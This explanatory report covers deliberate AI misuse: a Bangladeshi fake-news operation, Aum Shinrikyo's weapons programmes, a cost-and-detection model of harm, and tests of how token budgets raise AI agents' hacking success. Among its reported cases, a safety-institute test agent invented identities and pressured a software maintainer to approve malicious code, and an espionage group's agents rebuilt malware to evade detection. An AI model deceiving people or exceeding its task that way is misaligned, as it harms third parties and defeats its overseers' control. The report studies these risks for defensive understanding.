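# How money and tools let a malicious operator do more harm with AI, and what limits it

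## What a harmful operation needs, and what AI changes

Deliberate misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) means using an AI system with the intent to cause harm, for example by committing fraud, breaking into computer networks, spreading false news or, more rarely, trying to build a weapon. Current systems can carry out long tasks as well as answer questions. Someone with money can run many systems at once and pay people to do what the software cannot. Companies, banks and governments try to reduce the damage by checking identities, limiting computation and monitoring customers' activity.

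A case from Bangladesh illustrates what one person can now run alone with AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fake-news operation in Gaibandha District that supported the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024. The operator's small program sent requests to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and each request returned 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 picture descriptions. The operator then turned the text into audio and video, and a second program scheduled the videos on YouTube well in advance. The operation produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, in about a hundred batches. To produce as much, a newsroom would have needed writers, a picture desk and somebody to keep the schedule. Anthropic found no sign that the party had directed or paid for the work, and no evidence that the stories reached an audience beyond the accounts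 that carried them.

### Operators, agents and uplift

An *operator* is the person or group who directs an AI system and decides what it is for, such as the person in Gaibandha. AI companies also use the word more narrowly, for a business that builds a product on a model. An *agent* is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human input. A *tool* is anything the agent can act through, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment method. The Bangladeshi program was cruder than an agent because it repeated one fixed request. An agent with the same goal could have looked up the day's news, written the stories, posted them, read the reactions and changed its approach.

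Companies bill for this work by the *token*, a small unit of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. A model uses tokens for everything it reads or writes, so a *token budget*, the number of tokens an agent may use on one task, measures how much computation the operator has bought for that task. Software usually connects to a paid model with an *API key*, a secret code that gives access to the service and determines whose account is billed. If someone uses a stolen key, the owner is billed and the activity appears under the owner's name.

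*Uplift* is how much more an operator achieves with AI than without it. Anthropic looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Uplift is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same operation both with and without the model. It also depends on what is counted. In Gaibandha, AI greatly increased the number of headlines produced per day but may have barely changed the number of people misled.

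An agent can also cause harm that its operator never wanted. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. One agent invented online identities and pressed the maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code, which the maintainer rejected. No one had specifically told the agent to deceive anybody. The institute had deliberately switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters and given the agents open internet access, and some of its prompts contained mistakes, so these counts are weak evidence of how often such things happen in ordinary use.

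Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind an incident. She saw the more immediate danger in people who deliberately give capable agents the tools and access to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, put more weight on agents exceeding their instructions, a problem that has appeared at several developers and that nobody yet knows how to remove. Both can be right, but the two problems need different remedies. Better training and tighter containment might keep an agent within its instructions, but a criminal could still use a perfectly obedient agent to do harm. This report covers only deliberate misuse, and the barriers against it have to work on an operator who is trying to get past them.

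### Six things a large project needs

A large harmful project needs much of what a lawful one needs, but it must also go undiscovered for long enough to succeed. AI and money each meet some of these needs, and each leaves different ones unmet.

| Need | What AI can supply | What money can buy | What neither supplies easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Written knowledge, software, translation and advice at any hour | Specialists, training and equipment | Practised hands, and the judgment to tell good advice from bad |
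| Labour | Agents that do desk work side by side | Staff, and hired workers who do one piece, often without knowing its purpose | People who know the purpose and stay loyal |
| Money | Cheaper desk work, and help with frauds that bring money in | Further income, if the operator invests it | Payments that no bank or exchange questions |
| Access to systems | Help in finding weak points and in running many accounts | Subscriptions, accounts and stolen logins | Access that lasts once the owner notices |
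| Physical goods | Searches, correspondence and bookkeeping | Most ordinary goods, premises and transport | Goods that sellers restrict or report |
| Time without discovery | Faster work with fewer accomplices | Intermediaries and separate premises | The silence of victims, neighbours and suppliers |

The evidence for the AI column is strongest for desk work. Anthropic concludes that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools that once separated well-funded state hackers from individuals. Its cases outside hacking are similar. One operator who did not know Arabic kept up conversations in Syrian dialect, and a Chinese intelligence desk that had once needed several teams of analysts shrank to a single office. These are a company's judgments about its own customers, made without a comparison group, and they cover only reading, writing and programming. They do not show that a model can replace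 a person who has to handle materials, meet a supplier or keep a nervous accomplice from going to the police.

An operator can also use some of the six needs to obtain others. Money buys skill and labour, through wages or AI tokens, and a stolen API key provides computation without payment. Time without discovery is harder to obtain, because most purchases and hires leave a trace or add a person who knows something about the operation.

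### Aum Shinrikyo: wealth and staff before AI

Aum Shinrikyo began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo and became an apocalyptic cult under its founder, Shoko Asahara. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the cult's weapons programmes with the help of former insiders. The cult is best known for releasing nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000, according to figures that Wittes (2011) quotes in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*.

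Few private groups have had the cult's resources. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), which draws on a staff investigation soon after the attack, gives a Japanese government estimate of about $1 billion in assets. Most of the officials and experts the staff interviewed put the membership at 40,000 to 60,000 worldwide. The cult recruited on university campuses and attracted graduates in physics, chemistry, medicine and engineering. One of its "ministries", for science and technology, reportedly had more than 300 members. The cult also recruited soldiers and police officers, and some of the soldiers warned it of a coming police raid.

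Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme nevertheless failed. Bleek explains in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and repeatedly attempted biological attacks, but that these harmed nobody as far as anyone can tell. The chemical programme did kill people, and Wittes reprints the study's conclusion that it was more capable than the subway attack alone would suggest. Money and staff were therefore enough for chemical weapons but not biological ones, and even the chemical programme had accidents and failed attempts.

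The science explains part of this, and how the cult ran itself explains much of the rest. Its leaders did the key work themselves to keep it secret. Bleek, who took part in the early stages of the research, counts roughly a dozen members of the inner circle who personally carried out crimes, while ordinary members staffed facilities and often did not know what they were helping with. This protected the secret, but it also cut the programmes off from many of the trained people the cult had worked hard to recruit.

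Asahara's authority similarly helped and hindered the work. He could start and fund a programme at will, but control of it then went to people who were badly placed to judge it. The head of the biological work had trained in a related field and lacked the practical experience the job required. Leaders also exaggerated their projects' progress to please Asahara, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), so he decided where the money went with a false picture of what it was buying.

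Danzig and colleagues call the police pursuit of the cult remarkably lax, and at the time no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas. Even so, the fear of a raid set the cult back. In 1990 the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. The cult took the arrests as a sign that a raid was near and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, as Bleek recounts. It did not resume the biological work until 1992. The fear of a raid also kept the cult away from legitimate suppliers who might have remembered its orders.

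The cult's failure offers only limited comfort, because it is a single and very strange case. Bleek thinks the cult failed as much because it bungled the work as because the task was inherently difficult, and a later group may bungle less. The cult also kept trying after each failure, which is why Danzig and colleagues read failed attempts as a warning that a persistent group may eventually succeed.

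AI most directly affects the trade-off between secrecy and skill. An operator who can ask a model a question needs to let one fewer specialist in on the plan, and using an agent for paperwork means one fewer person who might tell a friend. But a commercial model runs on a company's computers, and the company can examine how customers use it. Anthropic reports that three Iranian propaganda operations hid their location when they signed up for Claude, then repeatedly named their institutions and their own roles in conversations with it. The operator therefore relies on fewer accomplices who might talk but leaves a log that someone might read, unless the model runs on the operator's own hardware. It is less clear how AI would have helped with the cult's other problems. A leader who rewards flattering reports will still get them from his staff, and he can't use a model to make certain that the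 police aren't coming.

### Where the evidence comes from

Knowledge about misuse comes from a few kinds of sources, each of which misses something. AI companies publish reports on the accounts they have banned. They can see in great detail what an operator asked for, but they often can't follow the operation once the text or code leaves their service, so many of their cases end without a firm account of the harm done. They also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found between December 2025 and August 2026.

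Controlled tests come closer to measuring uplift, because researchers can give an AI system to one group of people but not another and compare the results. Researchers can also give AI agents a task directly, as the UK institute did. But these tests are not fully realistic. They may remove safeguards that a real operator would have to get past, or leave out the fear, problems with suppliers and quarrels that wore down Aum Shinrikyo.

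Studies of illicit markets record the prices sellers ask for accounts, stolen data or services. An asking price shows that an offer exists, but the buyer may get something worthless or nothing at all. Financial-crime bodies collect reports from banks, police forces and victims, so they can see how money moves. But they often cannot tell whether the fraudster used AI, and they miss frauds that victims are too ashamed to report.

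Except for the controlled tests, all of this evidence depends on somebody noticing the operation, and detected cases are not a random sample of operations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 careless and 100 careful operators, and a company catches half of the careless ones and one in twenty of the careful ones. Its files will then contain 50 careless operators and five careful ones. A reader would conclude that about nine in ten operators are careless, when the true share is half. Operators who run a model on their own machines will not be in the files.

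The error can also be towards too much alarm, because companies and newspapers pick out striking cases and failed attempts tend to leave no record. The authorities did not notice Aum Shinrikyo's first biological attacks, in 1990. Outsiders know about them because the cult later succeeded with a different weapon, the police arrested its leaders, and some of them agreed to talk. A group that failed in the same way and then gave up would not appear in any count.

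## A simple model of scale, cost and detection

The harm from an operation depends on how many attempts the operator makes, how often they succeed and how much each success costs the victims. Multiplying the three gives the expected harm, meaning the average over many operations of the same kind:

expected harm = N × p × L

N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that any one of them succeeds, and L is the loss from a success. An attempt might be one fraudulent message or one try at breaking into a company's network. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same formula to estimate yearly losses from AI-assisted attacks, but splits N into the number of attackers and the number of attacks each one launches. Its inputs come from crime data and expert judgment. The worked example below uses illustrative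 numbers to show how N, p and L interact, and does not describe any real operation.

### What a budget buys

Money affects the formula through N. Suppose the operator has a budget B and pays a running cost c for each attempt, mostly for computation. Each attempt carries a chance h that the AI company notices and closes the account. The operator must then pay a replacement cost R to get another working account. The company may also set a quota of q attempts per account.

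The operator always gets to make the first attempt on a new account. The second happens only if the account survived the first, which has probability 1 − h, the third has probability (1 − h)², and so on up to attempt q. Adding these up gives the average number of attempts per account:

A = (1 − (1 − h)^q) / h

Without a quota this becomes 1/h, so an account with a one-in-a-thousand chance of closure per attempt lasts for 1,000 attempts on average. Each attempt costs c plus its share of an account, R/A, and the budget therefore pays for

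N = B / (c + R/A)

Suppose the budget is $1,000,000, the running cost is $1, h = 0.001 and the average loss per attempt (pL) is $10. The loss would average $10 if, for example, one attempt in a thousand succeeded and each success cost a victim $10,000.

| Cost of replacing an account | Expected harm, no quota | Expected harm, 100 attempts per account |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | about $9.5 million | about $6.6 million |
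| $9,000 | $1 million | about $105,000 |

Quotas and bans reduce harm substantially only when accounts are expensive to replace. When an account costs $50, bans add only five cents to the $1 price of an attempt. The quota forces the operator to get a new account after about 95 attempts, but that adds only 53 cents per attempt and reduces harm by less than a third. When an account costs $9,000, the same quota adds almost $95 per attempt and removes about nine-tenths of the harm.

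Better detection is limited in the same way. If the company became ten times as likely to catch each attempt, harm without a quota would fall from $9.5 million to $6.7 million with $50 accounts, but from $1 million to about $110,000 with $9,000 accounts. Real accounts have sometimes been far cheaper than either. Google (2015) put the underground price of 1,000 Google accounts at about $170, or 17 cents each. At that price, the operator in the example would still cause about $8.5 million of harm even if the company closed the account after every attempt. AI accounts may cost more to replace than web accounts did a decade ago, depending on how strictly the company checks identities.

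Cheaper computation makes the replacement cost matter more. If there is no quota and accounts cost $50, cutting c from $1 to ten cents raises expected harm sevenfold, to about $67 million. If accounts cost $9,000, the same cut raises it by only a tenth, because the operator was already spending nearly all the money on accounts.

Without a quota, a replacement cost of $9,000 is also the break-even point. Each attempt then costs a total of $10 and brings in $10 on average, if the operator keeps everything the victims lose. With a quota of 100, the operator breaks even at a replacement cost of about $857. Someone who wants money has no reason to continue when the replacement cost is above the break-even point, though someone who wants to do damage might.

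### Why the hardest stage matters most

So far p has been a single number, but most operations succeed only if several stages succeed in turn. A thief may have to find a target, get in, take something and turn it into cash. The overall chance of success, p, is the product of the chances of success at each stage, given that the earlier stages worked.

Suppose an operation has four stages that each succeed nine times in ten and one that succeeds one time in a hundred. The overall chance of success is 0.9⁴ × 0.01, or about 0.0066. An AI system that made all four easy stages perfect would raise this only to 0.01, about 1.5 times as high. Doubling the chance at the hard stage, to two in a hundred, would double the overall chance. Aum Shinrikyo's money could not get its biological programme past the hard stage.

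A defender, by contrast, can halve the overall chance of success by halving the chance at any one stage, even an easy one, and so can look for whichever stage is cheapest to obstruct. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and Enright (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, found such a stage in the spam business. They followed three months of spam and made more than 100 purchases from the sites it advertised. A handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the medicines, replicas and software on sale. Thomas, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, argue more broadly that criminals who build an operation from services they buy are exposed if any of those services disappears.

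Getting paid is often the hard part of theft as well. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that criminals can steal bank passwords in bulk but struggle to use them, because banks reverse most fraudulent transfers. The thief needs people who will accept the money and pass it on in a form the bank can't recover, and each of them is useful only once or twice. Herley thinks the supply of these people limits how much money criminals can steal.

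The hardest-stage argument is weaker if an operator can repeat the difficult stage. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 63%. A low success rate protects best when each try is expensive, slow or likely to attract attention, or when the operator keeps failing for the same reason.

The hardest stage can also become easier, and the next hardest stage then sets the limit. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) looked for the stages that traditionally took attackers the most time, money and skill, using Google's records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, data on real breaches and expert estimates. They saw the main risk as AI making those stages much less demanding, although the model they tested in early 2025 mostly offered attackers speed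 and scale. One of those stages, finding unknown flaws in software, has since become much easier. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group that used automated research on network equipment to find more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

### Cheaper attempts and marginal targets

Anthropic concludes from its 2026 hacking cases that agents reduce the labour and skill an attacker needs for each campaign but leave the potential payoff largely unchanged. It says this makes it worthwhile to attack targets that were not quite worth it before, and moves attackers towards running more campaigns with less human attention to each.

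In the model, an operator who wants profit attacks when pL is greater than c + R/A. A target that yields $5 per attempt on average is safe from such an operator if an attempt costs $10, but not if it costs $1. As the cost per attempt falls, more targets become profitable, so total harm can grow a great deal even if no victim loses more than before.

This fits with older work on cybercrime. Herley starts from the premise that an attacker's average gain has to exceed the average cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into money. He calls cost the "principal brake" on attackers and uses it to explain why most people with weak security never suffer for it. Some attacks, such as mass spam, cost hardly any more when the number of targets doubles. Others need work on each victim, and in his earlier *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* he concluded that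 attackers who do that work have to find victims worth well more than average.

Agents make the work on each victim cheaper. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that attackers used to choose between putting a lot of effort into one valuable target and putting a little into each of millions of low-value ones, and that language models could let them put a lot of effort into each of millions. In their example, attacking a program with 10,000 users is cheaper than attacking one with ten million, but nowhere near a thousand times cheaper, so criminals have mostly left small programs alone. If costs fell far enough, criminals would start attacking those programs too.

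When attacks cost less, attackers can also choose their victims less carefully. Herley supposes that one person in 10,000 is a profitable victim and that the attacker needs one success in 20 attacks. The attacker must then find a visible clue that is 500 times more common among profitable victims than among everyone else, which is very hard. If attacks became ten times cheaper, one success in 200 would be enough, and the clue would need to be only 50 times more common.

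As attacks get cheaper, defenders have to block a larger share of them to make attacking unprofitable. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) models attack and defence as a simple game. Attacking is profitable only while the chance of being blocked is below 1 − c/b, where c is the cost of an attack and b is the attacker's reward. If the reward is $100 and an attack costs $10, the defender has to block 90% of attacks to remove the profit. If the cost falls to $1, the defender has to block 99%.

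It is less clear how far this has already happened. Murray and colleagues' estimates for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, fit Anthropic's account quite well, because in them AI brings in more attackers against small firms but hardly any more against large ones. But in none of their nine scenarios was the number of attempts per attacker the main source of added harm, which doesn't fit well with a shift to higher volume. The estimates are also shaky. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, and the estimates for the other eight came only from language models playing the part of experts. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the humans expected a much larger increase in harm than the models did, in places by more than a factor of ten.

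Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, are more sceptical. They drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, and found little sign that AI had disrupted the business. It had mainly helped schemes that were already automated, such as search-engine fraud, social media bots and some romance scams. Beginners got little from AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts they already had. They also found that AI companies' safeguards and crowded criminal markets were limiting growth.

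The sources disagree partly because they observe different people. Hughes and colleagues left out state hackers and serious organised crime and published in March 2026, whereas Anthropic's hand-picked cases run to August. Anthropic's cases are good evidence that some operators can now work this way, but they can't show how many do. The forum study suggests that in early 2026 it was still a small minority.

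Carlini and colleagues expect payoffs to rise, because a language model can read through stolen material and work out what each victim would pay most to protect. They tested part of this on a public archive of half a million company emails. A model found about twice as many passwords as a conventional scanning tool and raised fewer false alarms. However, running even the cheapest models over the archive cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the tool. At those prices, the attacker gains only if the extra passwords are worth more than the added cost.

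Competition lowers payoffs. Schneier on Security's *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons* compares spam and password theft to fishing in open waters, where newcomers keep arriving until the average return is poor. In the worked example, an operator with $50 accounts could turn $1 million into $9.5 million. If such returns were real, others would enter the business, and p or L would fall as they competed for the same victims.

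The budget would also be unusual. *Silicon den*, by Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, analyses cybercrime as a form of entrepreneurship, with barriers to entry, ways to grow and limits to growth. In their summary on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, they write that criminals cannot raise outside investment and have to expand out of profits, with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". Few of them could start with $1 million, but a state or a rich group could.

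### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula treats attempts as independent, but agents make it easy to repeat a method. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who found one approach that worked and used it, with small changes, against about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each company has a one-in-ten chance of being vulnerable. If the chances are independent, the attacker can expect three successes and has only a 4% chance of getting none. If instead either all thirty companies share the weakness or none do, the attacker has a 10% chance of getting into all of them and a 90% chance of getting into none. The average is three in both cases, but a shared weakness makes it far more likely that all thirty are breached.

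Losses can be connected too. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals broke into one software supplier and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Counting that breach as one success with a typical loss would badly understate the harm. Bans may also be connected, which helps the defender, because a company that recognises one of an operator's accounts can look for the others and close them together.

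Defenders also learn, so p and h change during an operation. Murray and colleagues left this out of their estimates, partly because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models each side's spending on AI as a response to the other's. In its model, the more defenders invest in defence, the more an attacker gains from AI that weakens defences, because there is more defence to weaken. Anthropic saw something similar in a Russian espionage operation. A new detection rule used to slow such a group down, but this one had AI agents that rebuilt its malicious software whenever a security product recognised it.

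Average harm is a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. A certain loss of $10 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 billion have the same expected harm, but few governments would treat them alike. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare, enormous losses may account for much of the true average and are hard for experts to estimate. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adds that the worst cases come from attackers who barely care about cost, such as a state preparing to disrupt another country's finances. Higher costs steer ordinary criminals away from the best-defended shared systems but have little effect on these attackers. A barrier could therefore reduce average harm substantially while leaving the chance of a disaster almost unchanged.

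Operators driven by ideology also ignore the break-even point, though a budget can still limit them. In the worked example, an operator who does not care about profit would carry on with $9,000 accounts until the money ran out, causing $1 million of harm, or about $105,000 under the quota. In one of Anthropic's cases, a French-speaking political hacker avoided the budget limit by using stolen API keys for a month. Closing one of the accounts would also have cut off its rightful owner. The hacker tracked 42 targets, including European political parties and media organisations, and broke into at least 14.

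## Buying capability by buying computation

A larger budget can pay for more attempts, and it can also make each attempt more likely to succeed. An agent that runs out of tokens halfway through a task fails even if it was working well, and the operator sets the token limit. The best measurements of this effect come from hacking tests, many of them run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Hacking suits such tests because software can check immediately whether an intrusion worked.

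### One long attempt or several short ones

AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes using extra tokens for either one long attempt or several shorter ones. In a long attempt, the agent can explore, notice its mistakes and go back. Shorter attempts each start afresh, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the others, but they will all fail if the task needs more work than a short attempt allows.

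A model can take in only so much text at once. When the record of a long attempt exceeds that limit, the software replaces the older parts with a summary that the model writes. This lets the agent continue, but the summary can leave out details that the agent later needs.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, measured when an agent does better by starting again. They gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 programming and research problems with no known best answer. They rated the best solution so far in Elo points, which are also used to rank chess players. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If one side makes ten independent attempts and the other makes one, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so the odds are ten to one in favour of the first side. Using ten times the tokens for independent attempts therefore adds 400 points,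 whatever the problem.

At first, the agents often improved faster than that because they could build on their earlier work. Their progress then slowed until starting over would have been a better use of tokens. On one puzzle, splitting 100 million tokens across three attempts scored 264 points higher than one long attempt and 355 points higher than ten short ones.

Skilled people had an advantage on the longest problems. In programming contests, the agents levelled off within a day, while the strongest human contestants kept improving for days and overtook them. At least with the models of mid-2026, an operator could still get results from a specialist that they could not get by spending more on tokens.

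### Each gain costs a multiple of the last

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports tests that the institute ran alongside Irregular, a company that measures how well AI models can hack. Both gave the agents token budgets well above the usual ones, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

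If p₀ is the chance of success with t₀ tokens, and g is the gain from each doubling, the chance with t tokens is

p(t) = p₀ + g × log₂(t / t₀)

As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, and each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. The table fills in the line between those two points and extends it once beyond them. Its last column assumes that every attempt uses its whole budget.

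| Tokens per attempt | Chance of success | Tokens spent per success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 57 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million |
| 250 million | 42.5% | 588 million |

Every extra 12.5 points takes five times as many tokens as the last. In this example, the cost per success is lowest at about 3 million tokens per attempt, even though more than nine in ten attempts fail at that length. An operator who will accept any victim therefore has little reason to pay for long attempts, but one who wants a particular target may have to. In the real tests, the cost per success on difficult tasks similarly fell and then rose as the budget grew. AISI expects this because extra tokens also prolong attempts in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake.

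The multiples matter less when the starting price is low. With the limit at 50 million tokens, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Raising spending from $10 to $1,000 an attempt would buy between six and seven more doublings, if the pattern held that far and no quota stopped the operator first.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) found the same kind of curve at much lower prices. Each model attempted 39 hacking challenges three times each, with a cap on its spending. One inexpensive open-weight model solved 76% within 80 cents per challenge and 86% within $2.10. A larger budget made no difference when a model refused to work. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106, so their low scores reflect their developers' safeguards and are weak evidence of their ability.

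### How long a task the budget can reach

Another way to measure capability is by the length of the tasks an agent can finish. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the *80% time horizon*, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, and the agent may be much faster or slower. AISI gives each model many tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 80%. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

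AISI estimated that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the time horizon of the best models it had tested from about two hours to about 14 hours. For another recent model, the same increase raised the horizon from about 40 minutes to four hours. Newer models also made better use of the extra tokens. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

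The 14-hour figure is uncertain. It is longer than any task AISI tested, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI timed people on only a little over a third of the set, relying on experts' guesses for the rest. The best models solved nearly all the longest tasks even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, so there is little data on where they would start to fail. The evidence that larger budgets let models complete longer tasks is much stronger than the evidence for any particular number of hours.

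AISI also looked at the fewest tokens that any agent had needed for each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks. The tokens rose as a power of the human time T:

tokens needed ∝ T^α, with α between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. AISI also offers a rule of thumb that a task taking a person a minute needs thousands of tokens, one taking an hour needs millions, and one taking a week needs billions. This can only be a rough guide, because it rises faster than the formula predicts. Even with α = 1, an hour-long task would need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task.

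Reliability probably requires extra tokens as well. Raising the time horizon sevenfold, from two hours to 14, took 20 times as many tokens, whereas the formula suggests four to seven times as many. The formula describes the cheapest recorded success for each task, while the time horizon requires success in four out of five attempts. An operator who can tolerate frequent failure needs a smaller budget than one who must succeed on a given day.

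### From single tasks to whole networks

Each of these tasks tests a narrow skill, but a real intrusion requires many skills in the right order. AISI therefore builds simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps from first access to final goal. AISI later estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

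*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on this network. With 10 million tokens, the oldest model completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps and the newest completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needs no technical skill to raise the budget, only to let the agent run for longer. Even so, the best single run completed 22 steps.

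Within months, newer models completed the whole attack. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, to which Anthropic restricted access, succeeded in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. No model that AISI tested succeeded with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, so an operator could have paid for many attempts below that budget without completing the attack.

A full run of 100 million tokens was affordable for almost anyone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost at about $85 with two of Anthropic's models from late 2025 and early 2026, about $46 with one open-weight model, and $1.19 with another. But extra tokens do not fully make up for a less capable model. The cheapest model did worse on this network than a weaker Anthropic model from seven months earlier, even though both could use 100 million tokens.

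The newest results are for a harder network, Zero Energy. It has stronger security than AISI's earlier ranges and lacks the route that AISI deliberately left in those for the agent to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs.

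The price of a success fell along with the difficulty. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that a typical success took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429, but GPT-6.2 Astra only 15.4 hours and $168. The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. At $168 per run, $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 runs.

That measures only the cost of computation, and an operator would face other obstacles. AISI had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, whereas OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with tighter ones. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists further limits of the test. A setup error gave the agents more initial access than AISI had intended, as if someone had already got them partly inside. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no real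 users. However, GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more tokens or time, so the test doesn't cleanly separate the effect of a better model from that of a larger budget.

Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used 226 challenges based on current software and hardware, again with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. At the same price per token, GPT-6 Astra's successful runs would also have been much cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Neither model solved a challenge in the hardest category, and GPT-6 Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. In a separate set of exercises on evading security measures, the success rate rose only from 51% to 52%. An operator whose agent gets much better at breaking in but not at staying hidden still has to avoid discovery.

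### What a beginner can buy

A capable agent matters more if non-experts can use it. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared people using chatbots with an agent that did the work itself. The participants included complete novices and technical users, some with a background in cybersecurity, and had eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots gave them no statistically significant uplift, meaning any improvement could have been due to chance, and they almost never solved the harder challenges.

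The researchers later gave the same challenges to a publicly available coding agent running models from early 2026. Their instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and solving all of them cost less than $20 in total.

The later test used newer models and an agent that could act on its own ideas. A person with a chatbot has to understand the advice, carry it out, recognise what went wrong and ask a better question. An agent can run its own code, read the error and try again, and the operator pays for the tokens those extra tries use. The RAND comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each change. It also doesn't directly measure the agent's uplift to novices, because it had no group of novices who used the agent.

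At least one run was also easier than intended because the model used progress that another model had already made on the same target. But these flaws can't explain the large gap between people who almost never solved the harder challenges and an agent that solved them all. For tasks like these, a small payment for computation could replace skill that the participants did not gain from a day with a chatbot.

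Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that novices can already exploit many systems whose owners have not installed security updates, or will be able to very soon. There are signs of this outside the laboratory. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

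### Where extra computation buys little

Spending more on computation may improve AI models' hacking more than their work in most other fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested models in several fields with larger compute budgets than usual. They ran each model five times on every task under each set of conditions. The table gives the average gain across six models.

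| Test | Increase in tokens per attempt | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult academic questions | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| Research-level mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| Tasks on a computer's command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| Changes to real software | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| Health questions | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

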